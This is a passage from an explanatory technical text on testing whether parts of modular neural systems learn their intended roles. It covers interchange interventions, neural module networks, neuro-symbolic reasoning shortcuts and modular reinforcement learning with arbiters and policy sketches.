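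Another way to distinguish recoding from takeover is to put a translator between the part and its new partner. A translator that doubles every number repairs the recoded A. If the translator receives only A's output, it cannot repair the A that took over, because that A sends 11.263 for both trips and the distance is lost. If the translator also receives the details of the trip, it can calculate the kilometres itself, so a successful repair doesn't show whether A does its job.

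### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues use the same kind of exchange, which they call an interchange intervention, to test what happens inside a single network. The tester proposes an algorithm that the network might be following and uses it to predict the result of each exchange.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first adds x and y, then adds z. The tester chooses a place in the network that might hold x + y, runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, and saves the state at that place. The tester then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the state there with the saved one. If the state represents x + y, the network should now add 4 + 5 to 3 and answer 12 instead of 6. If the network gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, the chosen place holds x + y and the network uses it as the algorithm does.

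The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the tester can match each of its variables to a separate set of internal units, and changing those units always has the same effect as changing the variable. It leaves out detail but gets the causes and effects right. Few trained networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of exchanges after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

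Interchange accuracy can be low even when ordinary accuracy is perfect. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are true. It is right for all four input combinations. Each of its two internal units should represent one input, but each also responds slightly to the other input. Of the 32 possible exchanges, 6 give the wrong result, so the interchange accuracy is 81.25 per cent. One training step on a failed exchange corrected all six.

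Interchange interventions are also more selective than probing classifiers. The 2021 study with Lu examined a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probing classifiers found the relation between two noun phrases in nearly all the places that Geiger and colleagues examined, but interchange interventions showed that the model used the relation in only a few of them.

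Agreement under exchanges does not rule out recoding, as the fuel calculator example showed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that an algorithm still matches a network after any reversible re-expression of the network's variables. A designer who needs readable messages must therefore also check them against labels.

### The objection from flexible mappings

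A network often spreads one variable over many units that also hold other variables, so exchanging whole units would change those other variables too. The method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore learns a mapping from the network's internal state to new coordinates. The tester exchanges some of these coordinates and then reverses the mapping. The mapping is usually a rotation, which can mix the units but cannot do complicated computation.

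Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm for a task will match almost any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that every possible answer can result from some state. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then identify the original input from the state, calculate the algorithm's variable, and choose a new state that leads to the predicted answer. The mapping therefore performs the computation that the tester attributes to the network.

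Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible mapping, language models with random parameters reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy, although they could not do the task.

The best reply is that a mapping should work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that these networks implement the algorithms under a minimal definition, but argue that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in untested situations. If a child really compares two relations when judging pairs of shapes and faces, the child should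 be able to do the same with pairs of arrows. Their suggestion that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the necessary mappings is less convincing. It was true of one algorithm, where accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, but flexible mappings were nearly perfect for several others.

Another reply is to allow only simple mappings. With linear mappings, accuracy on the sentence task rose roughly as the language model learned the task, as one would hope. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear mappings can produce false matches. They tested the absurd hypothesis that a language model uses a masculine subject to choose "is" and a feminine subject to choose "are". The model has one internal direction that distinguishes the subjects and an unrelated one that affects the verb. A mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation could connect the two, so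 that swapping the subject's gender changed the verb.

They found a more plausible false match in a model that adds two-digit numbers. Swapping the supposed "carry the one" variable changed the tens digit as predicted, yet removing the part of the internal state that the mapping used lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They acknowledge that the model might have compensated for the loss, but the result is strong evidence that it normally adds without that variable.

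This objection matters less for messages between the parts of a fixed architecture, because the designer knows where the message is and can swap all of it without learning a mapping. It matters a great deal when someone searches inside a part for a variable or trains a translator. The tester should then use the simplest mapping that works, test it on new names or numbers, and try the same search on an untrained copy of the part. If the search also succeeds on the untrained copy, the match is weak evidence of what the part learned.

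### What a passed test covers

A test result applies only to the conditions tested. If a reader follows all 200 rewritten passages, its true failure rate on questions of that kind is probably below about 1.5 per cent. But if those were all yes-or-no questions about short passages, the reader could still rely on memory when someone asks for a date or supplies ten pages. In the study of sentence pairs, Geiger and colleagues found that the proposed algorithms matched the language model only on subsets of the 1,000 examples they tested. The test record should therefore state the kinds of input, the partners and the version of the system, and a change to any of them is a reason to test again.

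## Checking networks wired to follow a known program

Neural module networks, the question-answering systems described earlier, run a short program of learned modules. To count the black dogs in a photograph, the network runs count(filter[black](find[dogs])), starting with the innermost step. People can read the program, so they can tell what each module should output.

In the version Subramanian and colleagues tested on photographs, an object detector draws boxes around the objects, and each module then gives every box a probability. Suppose the boxes contain a black dog, a brown dog and a black cat. The find module should pick out both dogs, (1, 1, 0), and filter should keep only the black one, (1, 0, 0), so count returns 1. If find outputs (1, 0, 0) instead, it has already done filter's job, but count still returns 1.

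### Scoring each module

In the photograph task, NLVR2, the network is given two pictures and a sentence and judges whether the sentence is true, so each example provides one bit of feedback for all the modules together. The researchers supplied correct programs in both training and testing. In the text task, DROP, the network answers questions about passages such as match reports. It learned to write its own programs, in most versions with help from 4,000 example programs, and the researchers supplied correct programs only when scoring the modules.

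Subramanian and colleagues scored each module on photographs by comparing the boxes it gave a probability above 0.5 with the boxes annotators had drawn. Two boxes matched if their overlap covered more than half of their combined area. The score, F1, combines the share of the module's chosen boxes that matched an annotated box with the share of annotated boxes that the module found. A perfect module would average only 0.89, because the object detector sometimes draws no suitable box.

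For text, each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. The score is the negative logarithm of the total probability on each correct phrase, summed over the phrases, so lower is better. A module that puts half its probability on a single correct phrase scores 0.69. With three correct phrases, the best possible score is 3 × ln 3, or about 3.3, because the phrases must share the probability. The scores are therefore useful for comparing the same module in two systems, but not different modules.

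The table gives the results for photographs. The relocate module moves from an object to something connected with it, such as a dog's tongue.

| Version of the network | Accuracy (%) | All modules (F1) | find | filter | relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Counter that only adds | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Small counter that allows for overlaps | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
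| Small counter, surrounding words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Small counter, find and filter pretrained | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Small counter with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The flexible version was the most accurate module network but also the least faithful. Its find module was nearly always wrong, yet its accuracy was almost the same as the 71.7 per cent reached by a network with no modules. The repairs raised the overall faithfulness score from 0.11 to 0.47 out of a possible 1, but they lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and the relocate module got worse.

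Some of the remaining errors come from modules doing their assigned jobs poorly. The best version scored 0.71 at finding dogs, which are common in the data, but 0.05 at finding safety pins. The relocate module usually handles small objects, which are hard to mark with bounding boxes.

### Why a flexible counter takes over

The flexible counter multiplies each box's visual features by the box's probability, adds the results, and passes the total through a small neural network. An earlier network has already combined the features with the sentence, so the counter may be able to work out the number from almost any mixture of boxes. In one example, it correctly answered "three" even though find had given most of the boxes meaningless probabilities. Training can then reduce the error by adjusting the counter, which leaves little pressure on find and filter to improve.

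The second counter has no learned parameters and simply adds the probabilities. It can return 3 only if they add up to 3, so training on a wrong count directly adjusts the modules before it. Finding three cats instead of three dogs would also give 3, but the same mistake would give a wrong count in pictures where the numbers of cats and dogs differ. However, adding probabilities is a poor way to count boxes. Two overlapping boxes around one dog count twice, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5 per cent each count as one object. The third counter learns to discount overlaps and low probabilities, but has fewer than 300 parameters and does not receive the visual features. It recovered some of the lost accuracy without lowering the overall faithfulness score.

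A simple counter cannot stop find from doing filter's job, because count receives the same boxes either way. Find can do both jobs because language models represent each word in its context. In "red car", the representation of "car" also contains information about "red", so find[car] can return only the red cars. Subramanian and colleagues therefore hid all the words that a module was not supposed to use. After this change, find[llamas] found the llamas in a picture where it had previously missed them all, presumably because it had been selecting only the "eating" llamas mentioned in the sentence.

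### What changing one module does to the others

Removing a module can make the others compensate, as with the "longest touchdown" question described earlier. Subramanian and colleagues trained the text network without its sorting and comparison modules and report that its faithfulness deteriorated, with a score of 8.4 (lower is better). With those modules, the network scored 6.5 when trained with labels for intermediate outputs and 11.2 without them, so 8.4 is a deterioration only if the reduced network was also trained with the labels.

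Adding a module can also reduce faithfulness. One version of the network had an "extract answer" module that could skip the program and answer directly. Removing it lowered the score on the questions from 63.5 to 60.8 but improved the faithfulness score, where lower is better, from 9.5 to 6.9. The find module's own faithfulness score improved from 13.3 to 8.1. When the network takes the shortcut, the other modules aren't trained, and the language model that all the modules share learns to do the reasoning internally.

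Labelling one module's output can also improve other modules. In the text network, simple rules produced approximate labels for the modules that look up numbers and dates. The scores of those modules improved from 13.0 to 7.6 (lower is better), and the scores of the "find" and "filter" modules also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6 and from 16.9 to 10.7 respectively. Question-answering performance rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. For photographs, the researchers pretrained "find" and "filter" on questions from another dataset, such as "Are there any red cars?", for which the correct boxes were available. Neither method required people to label intermediate outputs for the task itself.

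More faithful networks were not always better at new kinds of question. On photographs, Subramanian and colleagues tested longer programs and unfamiliar combinations of modules, and the least faithful network tended to do best. In the text task, they trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested them on minimums and "less than". Adding labels for intermediate outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. But these labels also trained the network directly to find the numbers, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from modules performing their intended roles.

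### When training also chooses the module

A module network's program determines which module runs at each step. Other systems learn this choice during training, and Mittal and colleagues measured how well they learn it. In the weighted-sum task mentioned earlier, the system received the two numbers and a label identifying the rule, such as 2x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − 3x₂. Other tasks used sequences in which the rule could change from one position to the next.

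They compared four kinds of system. A monolithic system is one network that handles every rule. An end-to-end modular system has as many modules as rules, and each module produces an answer and a score that determines how much its answer counts. A third system chooses modules from the rule label alone, so the two numbers cannot affect the choice. The fourth has correct routing, meaning the experimenters assign each rule to its own module.

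Checking these networks requires measuring both collapse, where some modules go unused, and specialisation, where each module sticks to its own rule. One measure of collapse is 1 − R × (the share of work done by the least-used module), where R is the number of rules. One measure of specialisation is 1 − I/log R, where I is the information that the active module provides about the rule. For both measures, 0 is best and 1 is worst.

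In the earlier example, one of the four modules is never active and another covers two rules. The collapse score is 1, the worst possible, but the specialisation score is a respectable 0.25, because knowing which module is active provides 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule. Choosing modules at random gives a collapse score of 0, the best possible, and a specialisation score of 1, the worst.

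Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on 2 to 32 rules, using five model sizes and three types of network. The systems with correct routing performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. End-to-end modular systems usually beat monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin. These modular systems collapsed more and specialised less as the number of rules grew, which is when specialisation would have helped most. Choosing modules from the rule label alone reduced these problems only slightly. A shortage of data cannot explain the result, because every training step used new examples. The researchers did not tune the training settings, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

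Correct routing helps more here than in the dog program because the chosen module's output is the final answer, so the training label specifies exactly what that module should have produced. In count(filter[black](find[dogs])), find has no such label even when the routing is correct.

### Separate wiring and separate functions

The experiments by Béna and Goodman described earlier suggest that limiting the connections between networks keeps their functions apart only if the limits are extreme. Two networks, each given its own digit, specialised sharply only when almost no links remained between them.

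The structural measure in these experiments is Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of possible links between the two networks that exist. Q is 0 when all the links are present and 0.5 when none are. With one in nine links present, Q is already 0.4, but the networks had specialised only weakly. With 25 neurons on each side, cutting all but one of the 625 possible links in each direction raises Q only to 0.498. Nearly all the change in function therefore happens as Q rises from 0.4 to 0.498, so a high Q is poor evidence that the parts have separate jobs.

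To measure function, Béna and Goodman tested how strongly each network's activity was related to each digit. In one test, they froze the system and trained a classifier to read both digits from each network. If the classifier's score, corrected for guessing, is 0.9 for a network's own digit and 0.6 for the other, and the reverse for its neighbour, specialisation is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other measures gave similar results.

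Specialisation also changed while a network processed an input, depending on when information arrived and how much could pass between the networks. A test at a single moment can therefore miss that a part does its own job at first but later duplicates its neighbour's.

### Correct logic on top of wrong detectors

Neuro-symbolic systems fix more of the plan in advance. Learned detectors turn an input into symbols, such as "red light", and logic written by a person turns the symbols into a decision. Training cannot change the logic, so the logic cannot take over a detector's job or learn its private code. The detectors can still learn the wrong symbols while the system's decisions are correct, as with the earlier car that confused pedestrians with red lights. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

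Suppose two detectors each read a picture of a 0 or a 1, and the fixed rule is exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The table shows what happens if both detectors output the wrong bit.

| True bits | Correct label | Both detectors flipped | Label | Only the first flipped | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
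| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

XOR depends only on whether the two bits differ, so flipping one detector makes every label wrong, while flipping both leaves every label right. The second part therefore has nothing to undo, unlike in the earlier argument about invertible functions, where it had to learn to undo the first part's code.

If one network reads both pictures together, the flip is only one of the 15 shortcuts counted earlier. The network could, for example, report (0, 1) whenever the bits differ and (0, 0) whenever they match. Reading each picture separately rules out every shortcut except the flip.

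### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave the general formula behind such counts. Let g be the true symbols, α(g) the symbols that the detectors report, and β the fixed logic. The count is the number of mappings α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g in the training data, minus one for the correct mapping. The theorem assumes that the picture determines the true symbols and that the symbols determine the label. It covers only detectors that always respond to the same symbols in the same way. If there is even one shortcut, a detector that can mix it with the correct mapping in different proportions has infinitely many more.

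The formula also shows how much each remedy helps. In three-bit XOR, for example, the label is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1, so four combinations of bits lead to each label.

| Remedy | Mappings that give every label correctly | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 | 65,535 |
| Reconstruct the input from the symbols | 4! × 4! = 576 | 575 |
| Provide the true bits for two combinations per label | 4² × 4² = 256 | 255 |
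| Both of these | 2! × 2! = 4 | 3 |
| Use the same detector for each bit separately | 1 | 0 |

Reconstruction requires a second network to rebuild the input from the reported symbols, so two different inputs cannot share the same symbols. This removes more than 99 per cent of the shortcuts, but 575 remain.

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on this task until they had 30 nearly perfect runs of each. Every run learned a shortcut when no remedy was applied, but none did when the same detector was used for every bit. This result depends on there being three bits, because flipping all three changes the label. If there were only two, a shared detector could flip both and still get every label right. The result also depends on sharing, because three separately trained detectors could flip any two of the bits without changing the label.

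They also tested adding two handwritten digits, with all 100 pairs in the training data. When one network read both digits together, 83 to 100 per cent of runs learned a shortcut, depending on the kind of system. When a single network read the digits one at a time, no runs did, because pairs such as 4 + 4 = 8 are then enough to determine how the network must read each digit.

### When the right answer is unique and training misses it

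A count of zero means no shortcut scores perfectly, but training may still fail to find the correct solution. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained systems to add digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each made up of two even digits or two odd digits. The equations they list allow six readings of the even digits and six of the odd digits, which gives 36 combinations, although they count 49.

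Labels for the digits 4 and 9 should in principle rule out all the wrong readings. If the network reads 4 correctly, then 4 + 6 = 10 determines the reading of 6, 4 + 8 = 12 determines the reading of 8, and the remaining sums determine 0 and 2. Reading 9 correctly determines the other odd digits in the same way.

These labels had little effect on their own. The scores below are F1 scores for digit recognition, out of 100. All the systems read each digit separately.

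| System | No remedy | Labels for 4 and 9 | Labels and an entropy penalty | Labels, entropy penalty and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 88.0 | 96.2 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.2 | 21.5 | 41.5 | 47.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.3 | 0.2 | 98.6 | 98.5 |

The entropy penalty encourages a system to use all the digits about equally often. It helped considerably when combined with labels, but no single remedy was enough for any of the systems. In Logic Tensor Networks, the labels interfered with the rest of training, so the researchers gave them very little weight, which may be why they did little.

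Semantic Loss has a different problem. It scored at least 99 per cent on the sums in every version, but its digit recognition never rose above 62 per cent. In this implementation, a small neural network sits between the detectors and the answer, so the system can learn to add symbols that have the wrong meanings. Like the flexible counter in the dog program, this network can learn to compensate for another part's errors, so training does little to correct them. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) likewise concludes that how a designer connects logic to a neural network is critical for preventing shortcuts.

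Adding a second task worked better. Marconato and colleagues gave the systems three pairs of digits. All three systems had a digit score of 0 when trained on addition alone, but training on addition and multiplication together raised the score to at least 98.

In the most realistic test, a system had to recognise 21 features in dashcam images and decide whether the car could go forward, stop or turn. If the detectors can learn any mapping, the number of mappings that produce the right decisions has about 900 digits. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on decisions but 39.4 on the features behind them. Adding labels for the features raised the feature score to 60.5 and reduced the decision score to 68.2. The labels did not help with left turns, because annotators had often failed to mark the relevant features and the detectors learned these omissions.

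### Choosing a remedy

Later work has added remedies but no general solution. Marconato and colleagues compare ten in their more recent overview. Several, including reconstruction, the entropy penalty and contrastive learning, require no labels for the symbols. Contrastive learning trains a detector to give the same output for slightly altered versions of a picture and different outputs for different pictures. These label-free methods all discourage a detector from merging symbols, but none excludes the XOR flip, because flipped detectors still distinguish 0 from 1 and use both equally often.

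Ruling out a swap requires some outside information about what the symbols mean. If the two XOR detectors are copies of one network, a few labelled pictures of a 0 and a 1 should be enough. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, one labelled example per symbol can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as labelling everything, provided that the network represents different symbols in separate clusters. *Right for the Right Reasons (2025)* applies this idea by comparing each new input with a small set of labelled examples of each symbol. This method prevented shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes, but not in the driving task.

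A designer can sometimes add a rule instead. For example, the driving system could have a rule that red and green lights are never on together. A detector that switches on "red_light" for a pedestrian would break this rule whenever a pedestrian stands near a green light. This approach does not work for addition, because any extra rule would change what addition means.

If shortcuts remain, the system should at least represent its uncertainty. When shown (1, 0), a system that cannot tell the correct XOR reading from the flipped one should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of one half each. Many systems cannot do this because they treat the two bits as independent. If each bit has a 50 per cent chance of being 1, all four pairs get a probability of one quarter, including (1, 1) and (0, 0), so half of the probability goes to the wrong label.

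One method, called bears, avoids this problem by training 5 to 10 sets of detectors and pushing them toward different solutions. When the sets disagree about a symbol, the system is uncertain about it, and a person can label that symbol first. Comparing systems is also an easy test for someone who has no labels. If several accurate systems disagree about the symbols, at least one has learned a shortcut, but agreement doesn't rule out shortcuts because they may all have learned the same one.

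### Predicting where shortcuts will appear

Checking a task for shortcuts before training can be computationally hard. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning (2026)* proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. One wrong mapping is enough to prove that a shortcut exists, but nobody knows an efficient way to prove in every case that there are none. Finding the smallest set of changes that would remove all shortcuts is also hard. These are worst-case results, and the paper also gives a procedure that can certify that particular tasks have no shortcuts.

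Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, compared such predictions with the errors of trained systems. Some shortcuts differ only in the names of their symbols, so an analyst can treat them as one failure. Others differ in ways that renaming cannot remove. The theory predicted that this second, more serious kind could occur in Xu's arithmetic tasks only when the answer was a product equal to zero. If one digit is 0, the system can misread the other as any digit without changing the product.

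In 40,000 evaluations, Xu found 94 cases in which a system gave the right answer after misreading the digits, and all of them had a product of zero. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of zero, the errors moved with it. However, this is a low rate, and the systems' ordinary mistakes in reading digits would have produced about 62 of the 94 cases. Most of the cases are therefore better evidence of poor digit reading, hidden by the rule, than of detectors learning a different job. The theory still helps testers by identifying which answers can hide a misreading.

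Xu also found that an earlier method can give badly wrong counts because it assumes that all symbols take values from the same list. A benchmark with coloured shapes has different lists for colour, shape, material and size, and padding them to the same length made it seem that renaming failed to account for 90.91 per cent of pairs of solutions. With separate lists, the figure was 0 per cent. The padded analysis also gave different results when Xu changed the order of the attributes in a configuration file. A task with a figure of 0 per cent can still have shortcuts, but renaming accounts for all of them.

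### When the rules are learned too

A network can go wrong in many more ways if training can change its logic as well as its detectors. Marconato and colleagues give the example of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd, with no training pairs in which the first digit is even and the second is odd. Suppose the detectors correctly output 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one. A learned rule that subtracts the second output from the first gives the right answer for every training pair, but gives −1 instead of 1 when the first digit is even and the second is odd. Labels for the digits would not reveal the problem, because the detectors are already correct. The tester has to try the missing combination or examine the rule.

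Language models that write their own programs can have a similar problem. The overview describes work from 2025 in which models were asked to produce both the symbols and the program for a task. The models achieved high accuracy even though the symbols they invented did not correspond properly to the input.

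## Checking learned skills in modular and hierarchical reinforcement learning

A module network runs each module once and then answers, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning acts many times, and its parts share control or take turns. The right output for one part can therefore depend on what the other parts will do later.

In modular reinforcement learning, each module learns values for its own goal, and an arbiter combines the values to choose the agent's action. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a bunny on a 5 × 5 grid that must find food and avoid a wolf. The bunny, the food and the wolf can each be in 25 places, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 situations. A food module that ignores the wolf faces only 625, and so does a wolf module that ignores the food.

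### Values that depend on who is in control

A Q-value is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and then carries on in some specified way. Later rewards count for less, because a reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a number below 1, and a reward two steps away by γ². Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a design in which every part has its own reward and sends an arbiter a Q-value for each possible action. The arbiter adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the one with the highest total.

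The parts can learn their Q-values by either of two standard rules, Q-learning or Sarsa. After an action that brings reward r, both rules move the Q-value towards r plus γ times a Q-value from the next situation. Q-learning uses the value of the action that would be best for the part, while Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole agent learns the best behaviour if its parts use Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning. A part trained by Q-learning computes the reward it would get if it controlled the agent from the next step on, but the arbiter actually chooses the actions. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Russell and Zimdars with naming this error the "illusion of control".

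*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the error stops an agent from doing anything. The agent can take goal 1, take goal 2 or wait, and taking either goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9.

| Action | Value from part 1 | Value from part 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
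| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each part values waiting at 0.9 because it could take its own goal on the next step. They cannot both take their goals on that step, but the arbiter adds the two values to get 1.8, which is more than the 1 available immediately, so it waits. The same choice recurs at every step, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. The problem disappears if the parts instead base their values on the arbiter's actual choices. If the arbiter will take goal 1 next, waiting is worth 0.9 to part 1 and nothing to part 2, and the total of 0.9 is less than the 1 available immediately.

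Laroche and colleagues saw the same failure in a maze game with 75 possible fruit positions and one part for each. With Q-learning and γ at 0.9, the player went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost approached. Lowering γ to 0.4 fixed this, but the player performed badly when rewards were noisy, because distant fruit hardly affected the values. Parts that predicted the arbiter's choices did nearly as well as possible and tolerated much more noise.

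Each of these parts had its own reward, so a separate training signal does not guarantee that a part learns its role. Testing each part alone would also miss the error, because part 1 easily reaches goal 1 when it has full control. A better test is to leave the arbiter in control and compare each part's predictions with the discounted reward it then receives for its goal. In the waiting example, part 1 predicts a discounted reward of 0.9 but receives 0.

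Hiding information from a part can prevent takeover, but it makes this role harder to learn. Laroche and colleagues prove that their method finds the best overall behaviour when every part sees the full situation. A part that sees only its own fruit can only estimate what the arbiter will do about the other fruit, and the proof no longer applies.

### Values on different scales

Adding values also requires a common unit. Suppose the food module gives north 1.0 and south 0.4, while the wolf module gives north 0.2 and south 0.5. The totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the bunny goes north. If the wolf module's rewards were ten times as large, its values would be 2 and 5, the totals would be 3.0 and 5.4, and the bunny would go south. The wolf module ranks south higher in both cases, and what it has learned about wolves is the same. Its assigned role is only to rank the actions, but the scale of its values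 also determines how much wolves matter compared with food.

Simpkins and Isbell recount a 2006 argument by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas that no arbiter can fully solve this problem. The argument treats the parts as voters and sets five reasonable conditions. The arbiter should work with any set of parts, and should choose an action if every part prefers it. Its comparison of two actions should not depend on whether a third is available. Multiplying one part's values by a constant should change nothing, and no part should always get its way. A version of Arrow's theorem about voting shows that no arbiter can meet all five conditions when there are three or more actions.

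Q-decomposition makes sense when a designer starts with one overall reward and divides it among the parts, because the parts' values then share a unit and can be added. The difficulty arises when someone combines parts that different people wrote for different purposes, and being able to do that is one of the main reasons for having modules.

Simpkins and Isbell's solution is an arbiter that learns from its own reward which module to put in charge in each situation. In their bunny example, the arbiter receives 1 when the bunny finds food, 0 when it meets the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. When they multiplied the wolf module's reward by ten, an agent that added the modules' values settled at a lower score, while the agent with the learned arbiter was unaffected. This is expected, because multiplying all of a module's values by ten does not change which action has the highest value.

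The learned arbiter has drawbacks. Someone has to write the overall reward, and an arbiter that sees the whole grid loses much of the reduction in learned values that modules provide, because it must learn 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 values, compared with 62,500 for a single learner with four actions. It also cannot choose a compromise action. If one action is second best for both food and safety, adding the modules' values may select it, but an arbiter that hands control to one module gets that module's first choice.

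### Skills with names but no definitions

Each of the bunny's modules has a reward that defines its job. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016), the subtasks have names but no rewards of their own. A policy sketch lists the named subtasks for a task, such as "get wood" followed by a visit to a crafting station. Each name has its own small network, which controls the agent until it outputs a "stop" action, and then the next network takes over. In a crafting game resembling Minecraft, the agent received a reward only for the finished object. The only thing in training that defined "get wood" was that the same network had to serve in every task whose sketch contained that name.

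Reuse narrows the meaning of a name, as the toll narrowed the fuel calculator, but it can leave similar gaps. Suppose that every sketch containing "get wood" continued with "use workbench". The first network could get the wood and also walk to the workbench before stopping, or it could stop halfway to the tree and leave the second network to fetch the wood. The agent would finish the object either way, so the reward would not determine where one skill ends and the other begins. The designer needs tasks in which different subtasks follow "get wood".

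Andreas and colleagues trained the networks on many crafting tasks and then tested them on two held-out tasks, each with a sketch of four subtasks.

| Method | Training tasks completed (%) | New tasks, sketch supplied (%) | New tasks, sketch learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per subtask name | 89 | 77 | 76 |
| One network that reads the whole sketch | 49 | 1 | – |
| A separate network for each task | 44 | – | 1 |
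| Subtasks learned without sketches | 47 | – | 42 |

The 77 per cent came without any further training, and Andreas and colleagues take it as a sign that the networks had learned the behaviour their names suggest. It is good evidence that the skills work in new orders, and much better evidence than the score on the training tasks. But the test used only two tasks and recombined networks that had trained together. It could also miss a "get wood" network that always walks towards the workbench, if the new tasks also need the workbench next. A tester could settle this by running "get wood" alone from many starting points and checking where the agent is, and what it is carrying, when the network stops.

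### Giving each part its own credit

Credit assignment determines how much training should change each part after a result. Policy sketches base this on the total later reward. If the agent collects the wood correctly but then fails at the crafting station, the reward is lower than expected, so training also makes the actions that collected the wood less likely.

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, compare this to a burrito stall where one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps. If bad meat makes the customers ill, only the second cook should change anything. They propose that, given the events of an episode and the current state of the parts, knowing how a learning algorithm will change one part should give no further information about how it will change another.

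Nobody can compute this in general, but a designer can check it by drawing the algorithm's calculations as a graph and looking for a hidden quantity that feeds into two parts' updates. Chang and colleagues treat each possible action as having its own part, which outputs a score for that action. Their results divide common algorithms into three groups:

- Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, all fail. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the same total enters every part's update.
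- Methods that estimate values from several steps of reward also fail, because one sum of later rewards enters the updates for several steps.
- Methods that use one step at a time, such as Q-learning and Sarsa, pass if the parts have separate parameters and no two steps in the episode lead to the same next situation.

They tested the idea on very small tasks with ten random seeds. An agent first learned to take actions A, B and C in order, and then the task changed to require D as the last action. A one-step method with separate parts adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. Giving PPO a separate network for each action helped, but PPO still unlearned the first two actions, which had been correct, and had to relearn them.

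In another experiment, agents learned one task, then a second, and then returned to the first. PPO with separate networks recovered the first task about as efficiently as the one-step method, so separate parameters seem to have been enough there. Chang and colleagues acknowledge they have no theory of when independent credit assignment matters more.

Independent credit can protect a part that is doing its job from another part's mistakes, but it doesn't define that job. It also applies only to a single update, and over many updates the parts adapt to one another and can still divide the work differently from the designer's plan.

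Splitting the reward by subtask is a more direct way to tie credit to a role. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that work over many turns. The method divides the reward for a run among a fixed list of subtasks. A review of the run identifies the step where each subtask affected the outcome, and the method concentrates that subtask's share around that step, so errors in the review can misplace the credit.

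### Options and their two collapses

An option is a skill with three components: a policy for choosing actions, a set of situations in which it can start, and a rule for stopping. For example, "go to the north door" might start anywhere in a room and stop at the door. A controller then picks the next option.

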